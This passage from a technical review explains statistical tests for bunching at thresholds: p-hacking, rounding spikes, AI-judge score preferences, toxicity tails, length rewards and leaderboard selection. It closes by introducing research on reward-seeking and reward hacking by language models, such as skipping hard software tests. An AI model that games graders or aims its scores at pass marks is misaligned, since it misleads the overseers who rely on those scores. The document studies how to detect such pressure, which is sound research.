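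Their counterfactual, the expected number of companies in each bin of the histogram, was the average of the counts in the two bins beside it. This can exaggerate the gap just below zero, because the average includes the bin just above zero, which contains the surplus. Suppose every bin would have held 100 companies, but 30 moved from just below zero to just above it. The four bins around zero would then hold 100, 70, 130 and 100. The expected count for the second is (100 + 130)/2, or 115, so the method finds 45 companies missing instead of 30.

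Durtschi and Easton (2005) argued in *Earnings Management?* that dividing earnings by market value, and the way the sample was selected, could produce the gap just below zero even if no company had managed its earnings. Companies with small losses tend to have lower share prices than companies with small profits, so the division moves the losses further from zero. The sample also leaves out companies without a share price for the start of the year, which more often have small losses than small profits.

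Suppose equal numbers of companies earn and lose one cent per share. If the profitable companies have a share price of $10, their earnings divided by share price are 0.001. If the loss-making companies have a share price of $1.25, theirs are −0.008. In a histogram with bins 0.005 wide, the profits fall in the first bin above zero, but the losses fall in the second bin below it.

More generally, the density of scaled earnings just above or just below zero is the density of earnings per share there multiplied by the average share price of the companies on that side. A break therefore appears whenever the average price jumps at zero, even if the distribution of earnings per share is smooth. In the example, the density of scaled earnings is eight times as high on the profitable side.

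However, a jump in price doesn't prove that companies aren't managing their earnings. If healthier companies find it easier to turn a small loss into a small profit, those left just below zero will be weaker companies with lower prices. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) argue in *Do Scaling and Selection Explain Earnings Discontinuities?* that scaling and selection do not account for the gap. Some earnings management still seems likely, but the estimate of 30 to 44 per cent depends too much on the shape of the histogram to deserve much confidence. Anyone who divides scores by another quantity before plotting them should check whether that quantity also jumps at the threshold.

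### Caliper tests on published results

By convention, a research result counts as statistically significant if its z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no true effect. Journals tend to prefer significant results, which gives researchers a reason to try several analyses and report one that passes.

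In *Do Statistical Reporting Standards Affect What Is Published?*, Gerber and Malhotra (2008) introduced the caliper test, which compares the number of results just above the threshold with the number just below. It is the two-bin comparison from the section on estimators, applied to z-statistics. They found a surplus above the threshold in two leading political science journals and put the odds of its arising by chance at about 1 in 32 billion.

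The caliper test therefore gives the same false alarms when the honest distribution is rising at the threshold. For instance, if every study in a field has an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant result, about 60 per cent of the honest results with z-scores within 0.5 of the threshold fall on the significant side. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2024) leaves caliper tests out of its comparison for this reason.

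Narrowing the window to 0.1 on either side reduces the honest share to about 52 per cent but leaves only a fifth as many results, which in a small literature may be almost none. Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026), in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, tested 291 estimates of how much schoolchildren fell behind during the pandemic. Learning losses are negative, so they looked for a surplus just beyond −1.96. Only three estimates fell within 0.1 of that threshold, and one of them was significant.

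This result provides almost no evidence about p-hacking. If each estimate were equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, all three would fall on the significant side one time in eight, so an exact test at the 5 per cent level could not have found a surplus whatever the three estimates were. With a window of 0.4, 11 of 16 estimates were on the significant side, a surplus the study marks as weakly significant. But the study tried ten window widths at each of three thresholds, so one isolated result is not surprising.

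The window held so few p-values because many of the studies were very large. The median sample had 50,000 students, and the median z-statistic was 11 in absolute value. Of the 291 p-values, 61 were so small that the computer recorded them as zero, and about 175 others were below 0.001. Few researchers would have needed to p-hack to reach significance. Luskova and colleagues relied mainly on other methods, and their preferred corrections reduced the estimated learning loss only from 0.14 to about 0.12 standard deviations.

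### A counterfactual for test statistics

A surplus of significant results can arise because researchers p-hack or because journals reject insignificant ones. In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the two causes using about 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals.

They began with several guesses at the distribution of z-statistics before any selection, including standard bell-like curves with heavy tails. They then assumed that journals never prefer a weaker result to a stronger one. If journals were the only source of selection, the ratio of published results to the original distribution could therefore never fall as z increased, so any fall must have had another cause.

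The published results had too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. Brodeur and colleagues estimated that the surplus made up 10 to 20 per cent of the tests that were only just significant. Most methods cannot distinguish p-hacking from selective publication, but Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) name Brodeur and colleagues' method as an exception in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*

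The weak point is again the original distribution, which nobody has observed. If some studies examine effects that are zero and others examine large effects, the z-statistics can have two humps with a dip between them even without p-hacking. To estimate this distribution, a later paper, *Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2020), fitted a curve to z-statistics above 5, where researchers have no need to p-hack, and extended it downwards. This has the same problem as fitting a polynomial outside the window.

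### Spikes that come from rounding

The data in *Methods Matter* led to a dispute about rounding. Researchers who collect z-statistics often have to calculate them from printed tables, where the estimates and standard errors have been rounded. For example, an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives z = 2, just above the threshold, but the ratio before rounding could have been anything from 1 to 5.

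Rounding can put more z-statistics just above 1.96 than just below it. Suppose a table prints the standard error to one significant digit and the estimate to the same decimal place. In units of the last digit, the standard error is then a whole number from 1 to 9. For each of these nine values, an estimate twice as large gives a z-statistic of exactly 2, which is within 0.1 above the threshold. Only two combinations, 15/8 and 17/9, fall within 0.1 below it. In a caliper test, the resulting spike at 2 could easily look like p-hacking.

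Kranz and Pütz (2022), in a comment on *Methods Matter*, adjusted for this. After the adjustment, the evidence of p-hacking at the 5 per cent threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences studies, which compare changes over time in two groups. It remained for studies using instrumental variables, which rely on an outside source of variation to estimate an effect. The results at the 1 and 10 per cent thresholds were largely similar to the original ones.

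In their reply, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes accepted that the bunching at 5 per cent was smaller for difference-in-differences studies, and called this their least robust finding. They pointed out that the bunching at 10 per cent had grown and that their other results held up. Rounding therefore explained part of the bunching but did not overturn the paper.

Analysts often undo rounding by replacing each printed number with a random one that would round to it, but the results can depend heavily on how they do this. Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, instead calculates the most that rounding could have changed the test statistic. This requires no random numbers, so another researcher can reproduce the result exactly.

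### Why honest p-curves do not rise

An analyst can examine the whole distribution of p-values, the p-curve, instead of looking for a jump at one threshold. In *Detecting p-hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2021) prove that under fairly general conditions, the p-curve never rises as p increases if there is no p-hacking. This holds for any mixture of true effects, so the analyst does not have to guess the exact shape the curve would have had without p-hacking.

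Take a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction only. Let h be the true effect divided by its standard error, and let c(p) be the z-statistic that corresponds to a p-value of p. The height of the p-curve is then the probability density of that z-statistic under the true effect, divided by its density under no effect:

e^(h c(p) − h²/2).

c(p) decreases as p rises, so the height of the curve falls if h is positive and stays at 1 if h is zero. With h = 2, the height is about 14.2 at p = 0.01, 3.6 at p = 0.05 and 0.14 at p = 0.5. The p-curve of a literature with many different effects is an average of such curves, so it cannot rise, because none of them does.

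The argument works for other tests if this ratio of densities never falls as the test statistic grows. That is true of many tests, including ordinary two-sided ones, but there are exceptions. A p-curve can rise without p-hacking if many true effects go in the opposite direction to the one a one-sided test is designed to detect. Tests with only a few possible outcomes can also be exceptions.

A hump just below 0.05 therefore suggests p-hacking, but its absence proves little. Suppose every researcher runs M independent analyses and reports the smallest p-value. If g is the honest p-curve and G(p) is the share of honest p-values at or below p, the reported curve is

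M [1 − G(p)]^(M−1) g(p).

Reporting the lowest p-value from several analyses is best-of-n selection. It multiplies the density at each p-value by a factor that falls as p rises, so a p-curve that never rose before selection doesn't rise after it. A test that looks only for a rising curve therefore cannot detect this kind of p-hacking, even if every researcher does it.

Elliott and colleagues also found a limit to how high the honest curve can be at any p. In the one-sided case the height is greatest when h equals c(p), which gives a limit of e^(c(p)²/2) for p-values up to 0.5. The table compares this limit with the reported curve when there are no true effects.

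| p-value | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporting | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Smallest of 5 p-values | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Upper limit for an honest curve | 15.0 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

If researchers report only the smallest of five p-values, the resulting curve falls throughout but exceeds the limit at 0.05 and 0.10. A test based on the limit could detect this selective reporting, given enough results.

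### p-hacking that leaves no trace

Faridani asks which kinds of p-hacking any test of this sort could detect. In an honest literature, each z-statistic is a true effect plus a random error that follows a standard normal distribution. This error smooths the distribution of z-statistics, so its density cannot jump, whatever the true effects are.

If researchers try another analysis only when the first one misses the threshold, the density does jump there. This kind of p-hacking is therefore always detectable in principle. How much data it takes is another matter. Suppose everyone makes up to two independent attempts in this way, and reports the larger z-statistic if the first attempt fails. If F is the share of single attempts that fail, the density just above the threshold is

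(1 + F)/(2F)

times the density just below it.

When half of all attempts succeed, this ratio is 1.5. When there are no true effects and only 2.5 per cent succeed, it is 1.013, so the jump is smallest where p-hacking contributes most to false discoveries. With McCrary's standard error and a bandwidth of 0.3, the jump would reach two standard errors with about 1,600 results in the first case and about 7 million in the second.

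Other kinds of p-hacking can be undetectable however much data there is. Suppose true effects follow a standard normal distribution, and every researcher runs two independent tests of the same effect and reports the larger z-statistic. Each reported z-statistic is then a normal true effect plus the larger of two normal errors. A literature without p-hacking would have exactly the same distribution of z-statistics if each true effect were the larger of two normal draws and each error were normal, so no test of the z-statistics can distinguish the two literatures.

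This kind of p-hacking stays hidden only if the true effects vary enough. Faridani proves that reporting the largest of k independent results is undetectable if the true effects include a normal component with a variance of at least 1 − 1/k, which is 0.875 for eight results. If all the true effects are zero, the p-hacking is detectable because the largest of eight results has a variance of 0.37, while results reported without p-hacking cannot have a variance below 1.

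Researchers can also report an honest estimate but choose the smallest of several standard errors. Under some independence conditions, this is undetectable in two-sided tests whatever the true effects are. If every true effect is zero and everyone halves the standard error, about 33 per cent of results look significant instead of 5 per cent. The z-statistics would look just like those from honestly reported studies with a wide range of real effects.

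Selective publication can also leave a smooth histogram of z-statistics. If an editor publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance that the true effect is positive, the published z-statistics look as though every effect were positive. In Faridani's example, a third of the effects are actually negative. A smooth histogram therefore doesn't put an upper limit on how misleading a literature is.

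### How well the tests do in practice

Even detectable forms of p-hacking are hard to find when few researchers use them. Faridani shows that if true effects vary over a range, a small change in their distribution can produce almost exactly the same pattern of results as a small amount of p-hacking. When the share of p-hackers is on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of results, no valid test detects p-hacking more often than it raises false alarms. With 10,000 results, 1/√n is 1 per cent.

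Elliott and colleagues simulated researchers who chose among control variables, instruments, datasets or ways of calculating standard errors. Some stopped at the first significant result, while others always reported the smallest p-value. The tests were better at detecting those who stopped at the first significant result, mainly through the jump or the upper limits. The hump that people usually look for appeared only in special cases. When researchers reported the smallest p-value, only the tests based on upper limits had any power. Power also depended heavily on the true effects and was often low.

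In these simulations, publication bias makes the tests more likely to reject, but it doesn't make p-hacking easier to identify, because a rejection then shows only that p-hacking, publication bias or both have occurred.

Faridani proposes a test that measures the distance between the observed distribution and the nearest one that honest reporting could produce. With enough data, it should find every detectable kind of selective reporting. In 19,155 z-statistics from 641 economics articles, it found distortions in all four types of study examined, including difference-in-differences, under each of four treatments of rounding. None of the seven older tests found distortions in all four types under every treatment. In 17,680 tests from 5,310 large medical trials, neither the new test nor the older ones detected any distortion.

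In a simulation, Faridani then had some of the medical trials switch to a different outcome after seeing the results. Only the new test detected this with meaningful power while controlling false alarms. Faridani designed the test, so an independent comparison would be useful. The test found no sign of p-hacking in the real medical trials, but this can't rule out the kinds that leave no trace.

A visible pile-up is also a poor guide to the harm done. Cai and colleagues distinguish slow p-hacking, where researchers make small changes to an analysis to move a result just past the threshold, from fast p-hacking, where they discard a result and draw a new one. Slow p-hacking produces the bunching that caliper tests are designed to detect. It resembles edits that stop at a pass mark, whereas fast p-hacking is closer to a retry loop.

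In their model, journals favour significant results, which exaggerates the average published effect. Fast p-hacking always makes the exaggeration worse. Slow p-hacking also makes it worse when journals are lenient, but reduces it when they reject most insignificant results. In that case, the published estimates would be mostly large if researchers reported honestly, and slow p-hacking adds smaller ones that are barely significant.

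Cai and colleagues applied the model to two collections of studies. They estimate that p-hacking reduced the exaggeration by as much as 54 per cent in research on behavioural nudges and increased it by 27 per cent in research on development aid. They call this evidence suggestive, because both figures depend on assumptions about the distribution of true effects.

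## Records from AI graders and training runs

Rounding in printed tables can put a spike at z = 2 without any p-hacking. AI graders can create similar spikes because a language model asked for a number tends to give some numbers much more often than others. Before inferring optimisation pressure from AI-graded scores, an analyst needs to know how the grader scores when nothing depends on the result.

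### The numbers that AI judges prefer

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the range of scores a judge could use. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer 2,284 questions and requests in mathematics, science, coding, chat and instruction-following. The same model then scored those answers on 13 ranges, using the same criteria and evaluation prompt each time. In further runs they tried ranges with awkward endpoints, such as 3.7 to 4.7.

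When scoring on a range from 0 to 5, the judge gave 78.9 per cent of the answers a 5.0. Many of those scores may be deserved, since GPT-5-mini can solve many of the problems. But answer quality doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because the judge didn't give the top score at a similar rate on other ranges.

| Range | Most common score | Share of answers | Same score rescaled to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
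| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

Kim and colleagues compared the rescaled scores with those from a range of 0 to 100. On average across the six sets of questions, 59.2 per cent of scores differed by more than 10 points on the range from 3.7 to 4.7, and 81.5 per cent did on the range from 6.2 to 7.2. On narrow ranges that end in a whole number, such as 6 to 7, only 14 to 16 per cent did. Scores on the range from 1.3 to 2.04 were also fairly stable, because the judge often gave 2.0, which is close to the top. So the large differences arise when the judge favours a number some way below the maximum, though the study does not establish why judges favour those numbers.

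Judges differ in how much their scores depend on the range. When the range changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 5.3 per cent of scores from Qwen3.7-Plus moved by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 99.1 per cent for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Scores also depend on the language of the instructions. On the 0.74–1.48 range, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score 14.3 per cent of the time with a Chinese prompt and 38.7 per cent with a Japanese one. A record that pools several judges or languages may therefore contain several unrelated pile-ups of scores.

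Another study shows more clearly that scores can pile up regardless of quality. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to rate solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, used most of the scale. Scores from two Qwen models clustered near 10, although five of the ten solutions to each problem were wrong.

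### How a favoured number produces a false break

Suppose a developer uses the range from 6.2 to 7.2, rescales the scores to 0–100 and sets a pass mark of 80. A judge that behaved like GPT-5-mini would give 1,335 of the 2,284 answers a score of 7.0, which is exactly 80 after rescaling. Even if every other answer scored 6.9, comparing the two bins around the pass mark would give z = 8.1, although nobody had trained or selected the answers against that mark. On the range from 0 to 5, a pass mark of 80 falls at 4.0, well away from the pile of scores at 5.0.

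Rounding in computer arithmetic can determine whether the pile falls above or below the pass mark. In the usual double-precision format, (7.0 − 6.2)/(7.2 − 6.2) gives 0.7999999999999998 instead of 0.8. A program that requires at least 0.8 would fail all 1,335 answers, and the analyst would see a pile of near misses.

As a check, the same judge can score the reference model's answers on the same range. If more than half of those also get 7.0, the reward isn't needed to explain the pile of scores there. Growth in the pile after training is still hard to interpret, because a judge that gives 7.0 to very good answers will give it more often once the model has improved.

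Better instructions improve calibration but don't get rid of piles. Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer. For mathematics problems scored from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 range fell from 64.8 to 3.2 per cent. For open-ended requests, it fell only from 97.1 to 71.6 per cent. Listing every permitted score worked less well in both cases. The instruction to give the maximum also moved the pile to the top of the range, which received 95.4 per cent of the mathematics scores, so a pass mark set at the maximum would still coincide with a pile.

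### Averaging judgements and using the full distribution

An evaluator can have the judge score a solution several times and average the scores. Son and colleagues collected 64 judgements of each solution and measured how much the averages of smaller random samples differed from the average of all 64. With eight judgements, the average error was already below 5 per cent of the scale, or half a point out of 10.

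Averaging repeated judgements of each answer breaks up a pile of identical scores only if the judge's scores for the same answer vary. Suppose an answer gets 7 with probability 0.6 and 6 or 8 with probability 0.2 each. About 60 per cent of single judgements are exactly 7, compared with about 22 per cent of averages of eight judgements. The averages are more spread out, but still centred on 7. If the judge gives 7 every time, the average stays at 7, and averaging scores that are all close to 10 leaves them close to 10.

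A method that takes less compute uses the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score before it prints one. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 10 per cent chance of a 6, 60 per cent of a 7 and 30 per cent of an 8, and gives another answer 30, 60 and 10 per cent. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the means are 7.2 and 6.8. With a pass mark of 7, only the first answer would pass on its mean, even though both have the same printed score.

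*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using the mean of an AI grader's score distribution with using its likeliest score, on pairs of answers that people had already ranked. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9 without writing out its reasoning, using the mean raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent.

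Simply giving the judge more scores to choose from had much less effect. GPT-4o's most likely scores for the two answers tied in 17 per cent of pairs on a scale of 1 to 9 and in 20 per cent on a scale of 1 to 99, which suggests that the scores clustered on a few values. When Wang and colleagues used the mean score, rounded to the nearest whole number, ties fell from 16 per cent on the shorter scale to 3 per cent on the longer one.

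Written reasoning can undo the benefit of using the mean. When GPT-4o explained its view before scoring, the average standard deviation of its score distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. The mean is then close to the most likely score, so scores cluster on the favoured numbers again. These judges are old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

For detection, the analyst still needs the scores that training or selection actually used, since regrading blurs the break that a retry loop leaves.

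### Toxicity scores near a ceiling

Classifier scores can also cluster near 1, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Zhou (2026) encountered this in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, while examining whether the shape of the upper tail reveals anything about a model that simpler statistics miss. Tail shape matters for optimisation pressure because training can reach arbitrarily high proxy rewards with almost no KL divergence if the reward model's errors have a heavy enough tail, as earlier theory showed.

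The study covered four models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. Each wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 prompts, and a classifier called Detoxify gave every continuation a probability of being toxic. Zhou took the scores above a high cut-off, such as the 95th percentile, and fitted a standard curve to the amounts y by which they exceeded it:

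share of exceedances larger than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). With σ = 1, about 9 per cent of exceedances are larger than 10 if ξ = 1, compared with about 0.005 per cent if ξ = 0. A negative ξ means the tail has an upper limit.

Zhou pre-registered the hypotheses, sample size and decision rules before the main runs. A difference in ξ would count only if the two models had nearly the same mean score and worst-tenth average. The fitted curve also had to match the data, the estimate had to be stable across nearby cut-offs, the difference had to exceed 0.10, and the confidence intervals could not overlap.

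Several findings turned out to be false. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the change was 0.009. On the probability scale, the four estimates of ξ at the 95th percentile ran from 0.91 to 1.21, which would indicate a very heavy tail, even though no score could exceed 1. The curve fitted badly for three of the four models. The fit was worst for Mistral-Nemo, where 14 per cent of the scores above the 99th percentile were crowded between 0.9 and 1.

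Converting each probability s to ln(s/(1 − s)) solved the problem by stretching out the scores near 1. With the cut-off at the 99th percentile, the curve then fitted the scores from all four models, and ξ was between −0.18 and zero, so the tails were light. At the 97th percentile, one pair of models still passed every test except stability, and an analyst who had tried only that cut-off could have published the result as a discovery.

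Zhou finally concluded that tail shape added no detectable information beyond the mean and the size of the tail. This conclusion rests on a single pair of models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, because the other pairs differed too much in their means or tails. The gap in ξ was 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and the test would have detected a true gap of 0.10 only about 46 per cent of the time. Zhou also changed the scale and the main cut-off after seeing the problems on the probability scale, though no pair passed at any of the five cut-offs. The result is therefore only weak evidence that tail shape is uninformative, though it is much better evidence that analyses of it can easily go wrong.

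The cut-offs in this study carried no reward, and the fit ignores every score below them, so the method cannot find a break. The scores piled up near 1 without any training against the classifier, which matters for anyone testing a safety limit of 0.9 or 0.95. Changing the scale as Zhou did is safe for a break test because it stretches the scores just above and just below the limit by the same factor, leaving the ratio of the two densities unchanged. Straight lines may also fit better once the scores are more spread out.

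### Limits and targets on output length

Output length avoids most of these problems. A program counts the tokens exactly, without bias towards particular numbers, and compares the count with a limit or target set in the training code. The three main kinds of length reward should leave different patterns.

A maximum-length reward ignores length up to a limit and penalises anything longer. A target-length reward falls steadily as the answer gets further from a set length in either direction. A turning-point reward rises with length up to a chosen point and then falls. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, used a turning-point reward to train models on mathematics without showing them the correct answers. If x is the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum and p is the turning point, the length part of the reward is

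1 − (1 − x/p)² for x up to p,

1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² for x above p.

It is 0 for an empty answer, 1 at the turning point and −1 at the maximum length. An answer in the wrong format cannot earn a positive total.

As in the earlier theory, training with a KL penalty of strength b should multiply the frequency of each answer by e^(reward/b). If the reference model's length distribution is smooth, this gives the following patterns.

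| Length rule | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Penalty beyond a maximum | A step down at the maximum |
| Generation stops at a maximum | A spike of unfinished answers at exactly the maximum |
| Steady penalty around a target | A peak with a sharp corner at the target |
| Smooth turning point | A rounded hump near the turning point, with no break |

When the reward penalises answers over a maximum length, lengths pile up just below the limit only if the model learns to finish before reaching it. Cutting answers off at a limit produces a spike there even without learning, because every answer that would have run longer is recorded at the same length. To tell the two apart, the analyst has to know which answers ended on their own. If the target length varies between prompts, the analyst needs a histogram of length minus target, because the peaks in raw length would be scattered.

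Xin and colleagues ran their training with a maximum of 3,072 tokens, a turning point at half of that and b = 0.001. If the reference lengths were roughly flat around 1,536 tokens, the formula predicts that the ideal trained model's answer lengths would form a hump with a standard deviation of about 34 tokens on the short side and 24 on the long side. Nearly all its correctly formatted answers would be within about 100 tokens of the turning point. Real training probably falls far short of this, and a histogram of lengths would show by how much.

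Xin and colleagues plot response length over training as a line, which shows the trend but not the spread at any moment. They also moved the turning point, which is potentially a very good test because raising p from 0.4 to 0.8 should shift the hump from about 1,230 tokens to about 2,460. However, the main results for these settings are accuracies, which stayed between 55.4 and 57.4 per cent and don't show whether the lengths shifted as predicted. The extreme settings are more informative. With p = 1, which removes the penalty for long answers, lengths quickly approached the limit and answers were cut off. With p = 0.1, answers kept getting shorter throughout training. The reward clearly changed the lengths, but these descriptions don't show how tightly the lengths clustered around the turning point.

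### Why average lengths cannot reveal bunching

Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, report that length penalties in their experiments shortened only the longest answers. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and cut it off at about 16,000 tokens. Before training, its reasoning had a median length of about 4,100 tokens and a mean of about 6,280, because a minority of very long attempts pulled the mean up.

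A length penalty can shorten the longest answers in different ways that give the same median and mean. Five answers of 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 14,000 tokens have a median of 4,000 and a mean of 6,200. A penalty might shorten the longest to 8,000, leaving two answers at that length, or it might shorten the two longest to 6,000 and 10,000. The median is 4,000 and the mean 5,000 in both cases, but only the first has answers bunched at 8,000. Someone looking for bunching needs the individual lengths, or at least narrow bins around the limit.

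Leaving out unfinished answers can also change the averages. Jayabahu and Adeleke estimated the point at which the model's confidence in its answer settled. In 13 per cent of attempts, the confidence never settled before the cap. Leaving those attempts out lowers the median length from about 4,100 to 3,700 tokens. It could also remove much of the pile at the cap in a histogram and make the limit appear to have little effect.

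A cluster of answers just under a length limit could come from a model that has learned to stop at the right time, because shorter answers are sometimes better. One model's accuracy on a set of problems would have risen from 66.4 to 82.3 per cent if it had always stopped reasoning at the best point, since further reasoning made correct answers wrong far more often than it corrected wrong ones.

### Choosing which version to enter on a leaderboard

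Leaderboards usually publish one score per model, but a developer may have tested several versions privately and entered the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) is about this practice on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

Choosing the best of several versions is best-of-n selection applied to whole models. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each wins half its votes in the long run. If each version's score is based on 400 separate votes, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and the best of the ten will score nearly 54 per cent on average. A single version that really wins 54 per cent of its votes would leave the same public record.

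A collection of submitted scores would not help much, because best-of-n selection leaves no break in their distribution. The published scores could look exactly like unselected scores from models that vary more in ability. The same problem arises when researchers report only the largest of several test statistics. The missing information is the number of private tests, which the leaderboard's operator may have. Collecting new votes for the published version would also help, since the lucky errors that raised its original score would not carry over to them.

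The current leader's score is the one threshold that might produce a detectable break in the scores. A developer who keeps testing versions until one takes first place is running a retry loop. An analyst could subtract the leader's score at the time from each new entry's score and test for a break at zero, but there would be little data. With 20 entries close to the leader, at least 15 would have to be above it for an exact two-sided test to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Even a significant result may only reflect developers who kept improving their model until it was the best.

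Developers can also train for the kinds of task that a leaderboard includes. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proves in a theoretical model that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot guarantee the best outcome for society if it leaves out some relevant tasks. Drawing hidden tasks at random gives developers a reason to train for a wider range, although over repeated rounds they gradually learn what the evaluator tends to ask. A model that specialises in the published tasks does get better at them, so its score there does not depend on a lucky error, and nothing unusual appears in the distribution.

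Small random tests can increase the gain from private selection. An average over k tasks drawn at random from a large pool has a variance of about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the model's scores across tasks, so cutting the number of tasks from 100 to 25 doubles the standard deviation. If each private attempt drew its own tasks, the expected gain from entering the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would also double. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer chooses one version before the draw, so their analysis does not cover this case. An evaluator who uses small random tests would probably want to limit the number of attempts.

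### Direct tests on training rewards

None of the studies in this section sets out to fit a bunching estimator or a density-break test to the rewards of a trained language model. Zhou comes closest in method, fitting a distribution to individual scores under rules fixed in advance. But Zhou looked at unmodified models and a cut-off that nobody rewarded. The length experiments have real rewards and known turning points but mostly report averages. So these studies don't show how well either test would work on a training run.

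Training runs probably produce enough data to detect the break. Xin and colleagues used 128 prompts at each step with eight answers to each, or 1,024 scored answers. Suppose a run of that size reached the optimum for the threshold reward in the earlier worked example, with b = 0.5 and the pass mark one standard deviation above the reference mean. The true θ would then be 2, and McCrary's formula with a bandwidth of 0.3 gives a standard error of about 0.38. Allowing for a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt raises the standard error to roughly 0.68, so the break would still be about three standard errors from zero at a single step.

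A complete log is harder to obtain. It would need to include every raw score at full precision from before and after training, the prompt for each answer, and whether the answer hit the length limit. It would also need the answers that a retry loop or filter discarded, so that an analyst could rebuild the score distribution before selection and compare it with the scores that were kept.

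## Experiments that rerun an AI system without the threshold

Economists learned a lot from the reforms in Pakistan and New York, but they had to wait for a government to make them. A developer who has kept a model's weights, prompts and reward code can rerun the same system at any time with the pass mark at 60 instead of 70, or with no pass mark. If only the threshold differs between the runs, the second run shows how the scores would have been distributed without the original threshold, which can't be observed in the first run.

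### Four possible comparisons

In practice, each comparison a developer can make changes something else as well, or leaves part of the pressure in place.

| Comparison | Question it answers | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model | How did this stage of training change the scores? | Training also improves the model, and earlier training may have used the same threshold |
| A twin trained without the threshold | What did the threshold change during training? | Random differences between runs, and the reward that replaces the threshold |
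| The same model told of a different threshold | Does the model aim at the threshold it knows about? | The model may recognise the test, or may act from habit |
| The same outputs scored by an unused grader | Did the outputs improve, or only their scores? | The two graders may share faults |

The reference model is usually the easiest comparison, because the developer already has it. But earlier training may have already put optimisation pressure on it. Suppose an earlier stage used the same pass mark and left a jump of 3 to 1 at that mark. If the latest stage raises the jump to 6 to 1, comparing the model before and after that stage shows only a doubling. To measure the whole effect, the developer needs a version from before any training on that score.

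To train a twin, the developer starts again from the same weights and changes only the reward, ideally by moving the pass mark. Deleting a pass-or-fail reward would leave nothing to train on, and replacing it with the score itself would add a new incentive for high scores. Suppose a model trained with a pass mark of 70 has 40 outputs in bin 69 and 190 in bin 70, while a twin trained with a pass mark of 60 has 80 and 120. The twin's step of 1.5 to 1 at 70 can't come from its own pass mark, and may reflect a grader that favours round numbers. The first model's step is 4.75 to 1, about 3.2 times as large, and the difference is most likely due to the pass mark.

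Twins also differ in their random seeds, which affect the order of the prompts and the answers the model samples in training. If pass rates vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference in pass rate between one run of each kind has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Training four models of each kind would halve this standard deviation, but scoring 100,000 outputs from each run would not reduce it. A break at the threshold should be less sensitive to the seed than the pass rate is. A lucky seed can make a model better overall, but there is no reason to expect it to create a jump at exactly 70, unless training happens to collapse onto a few outputs that score 70.

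Researchers can change the threshold stated in the prompt without retraining the model. If the cluster of scores moves to the new threshold, the model is probably aiming at it. If the cluster doesn't move, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that learned in training to stop at about 1,500 tokens may keep doing so whatever limit the prompt gives.

Researchers can also rescore the same outputs with a grader that wasn't used in training. If training raises the average score from 60 to 74 under the training grader but only from 60 to 66 under the other, less than half of the gain carries over. This comparison doesn't show how the outputs would be distributed without optimisation pressure, because the model still produced them under that pressure. It also depends on the quality of the second grader. If both graders give long answers higher scores, padding will look like real improvement.

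### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most developed experiment of the third kind comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change. The paper calls this sensitivity reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, which a model can do without representing the grader, for example by learning to skip difficult software tests.

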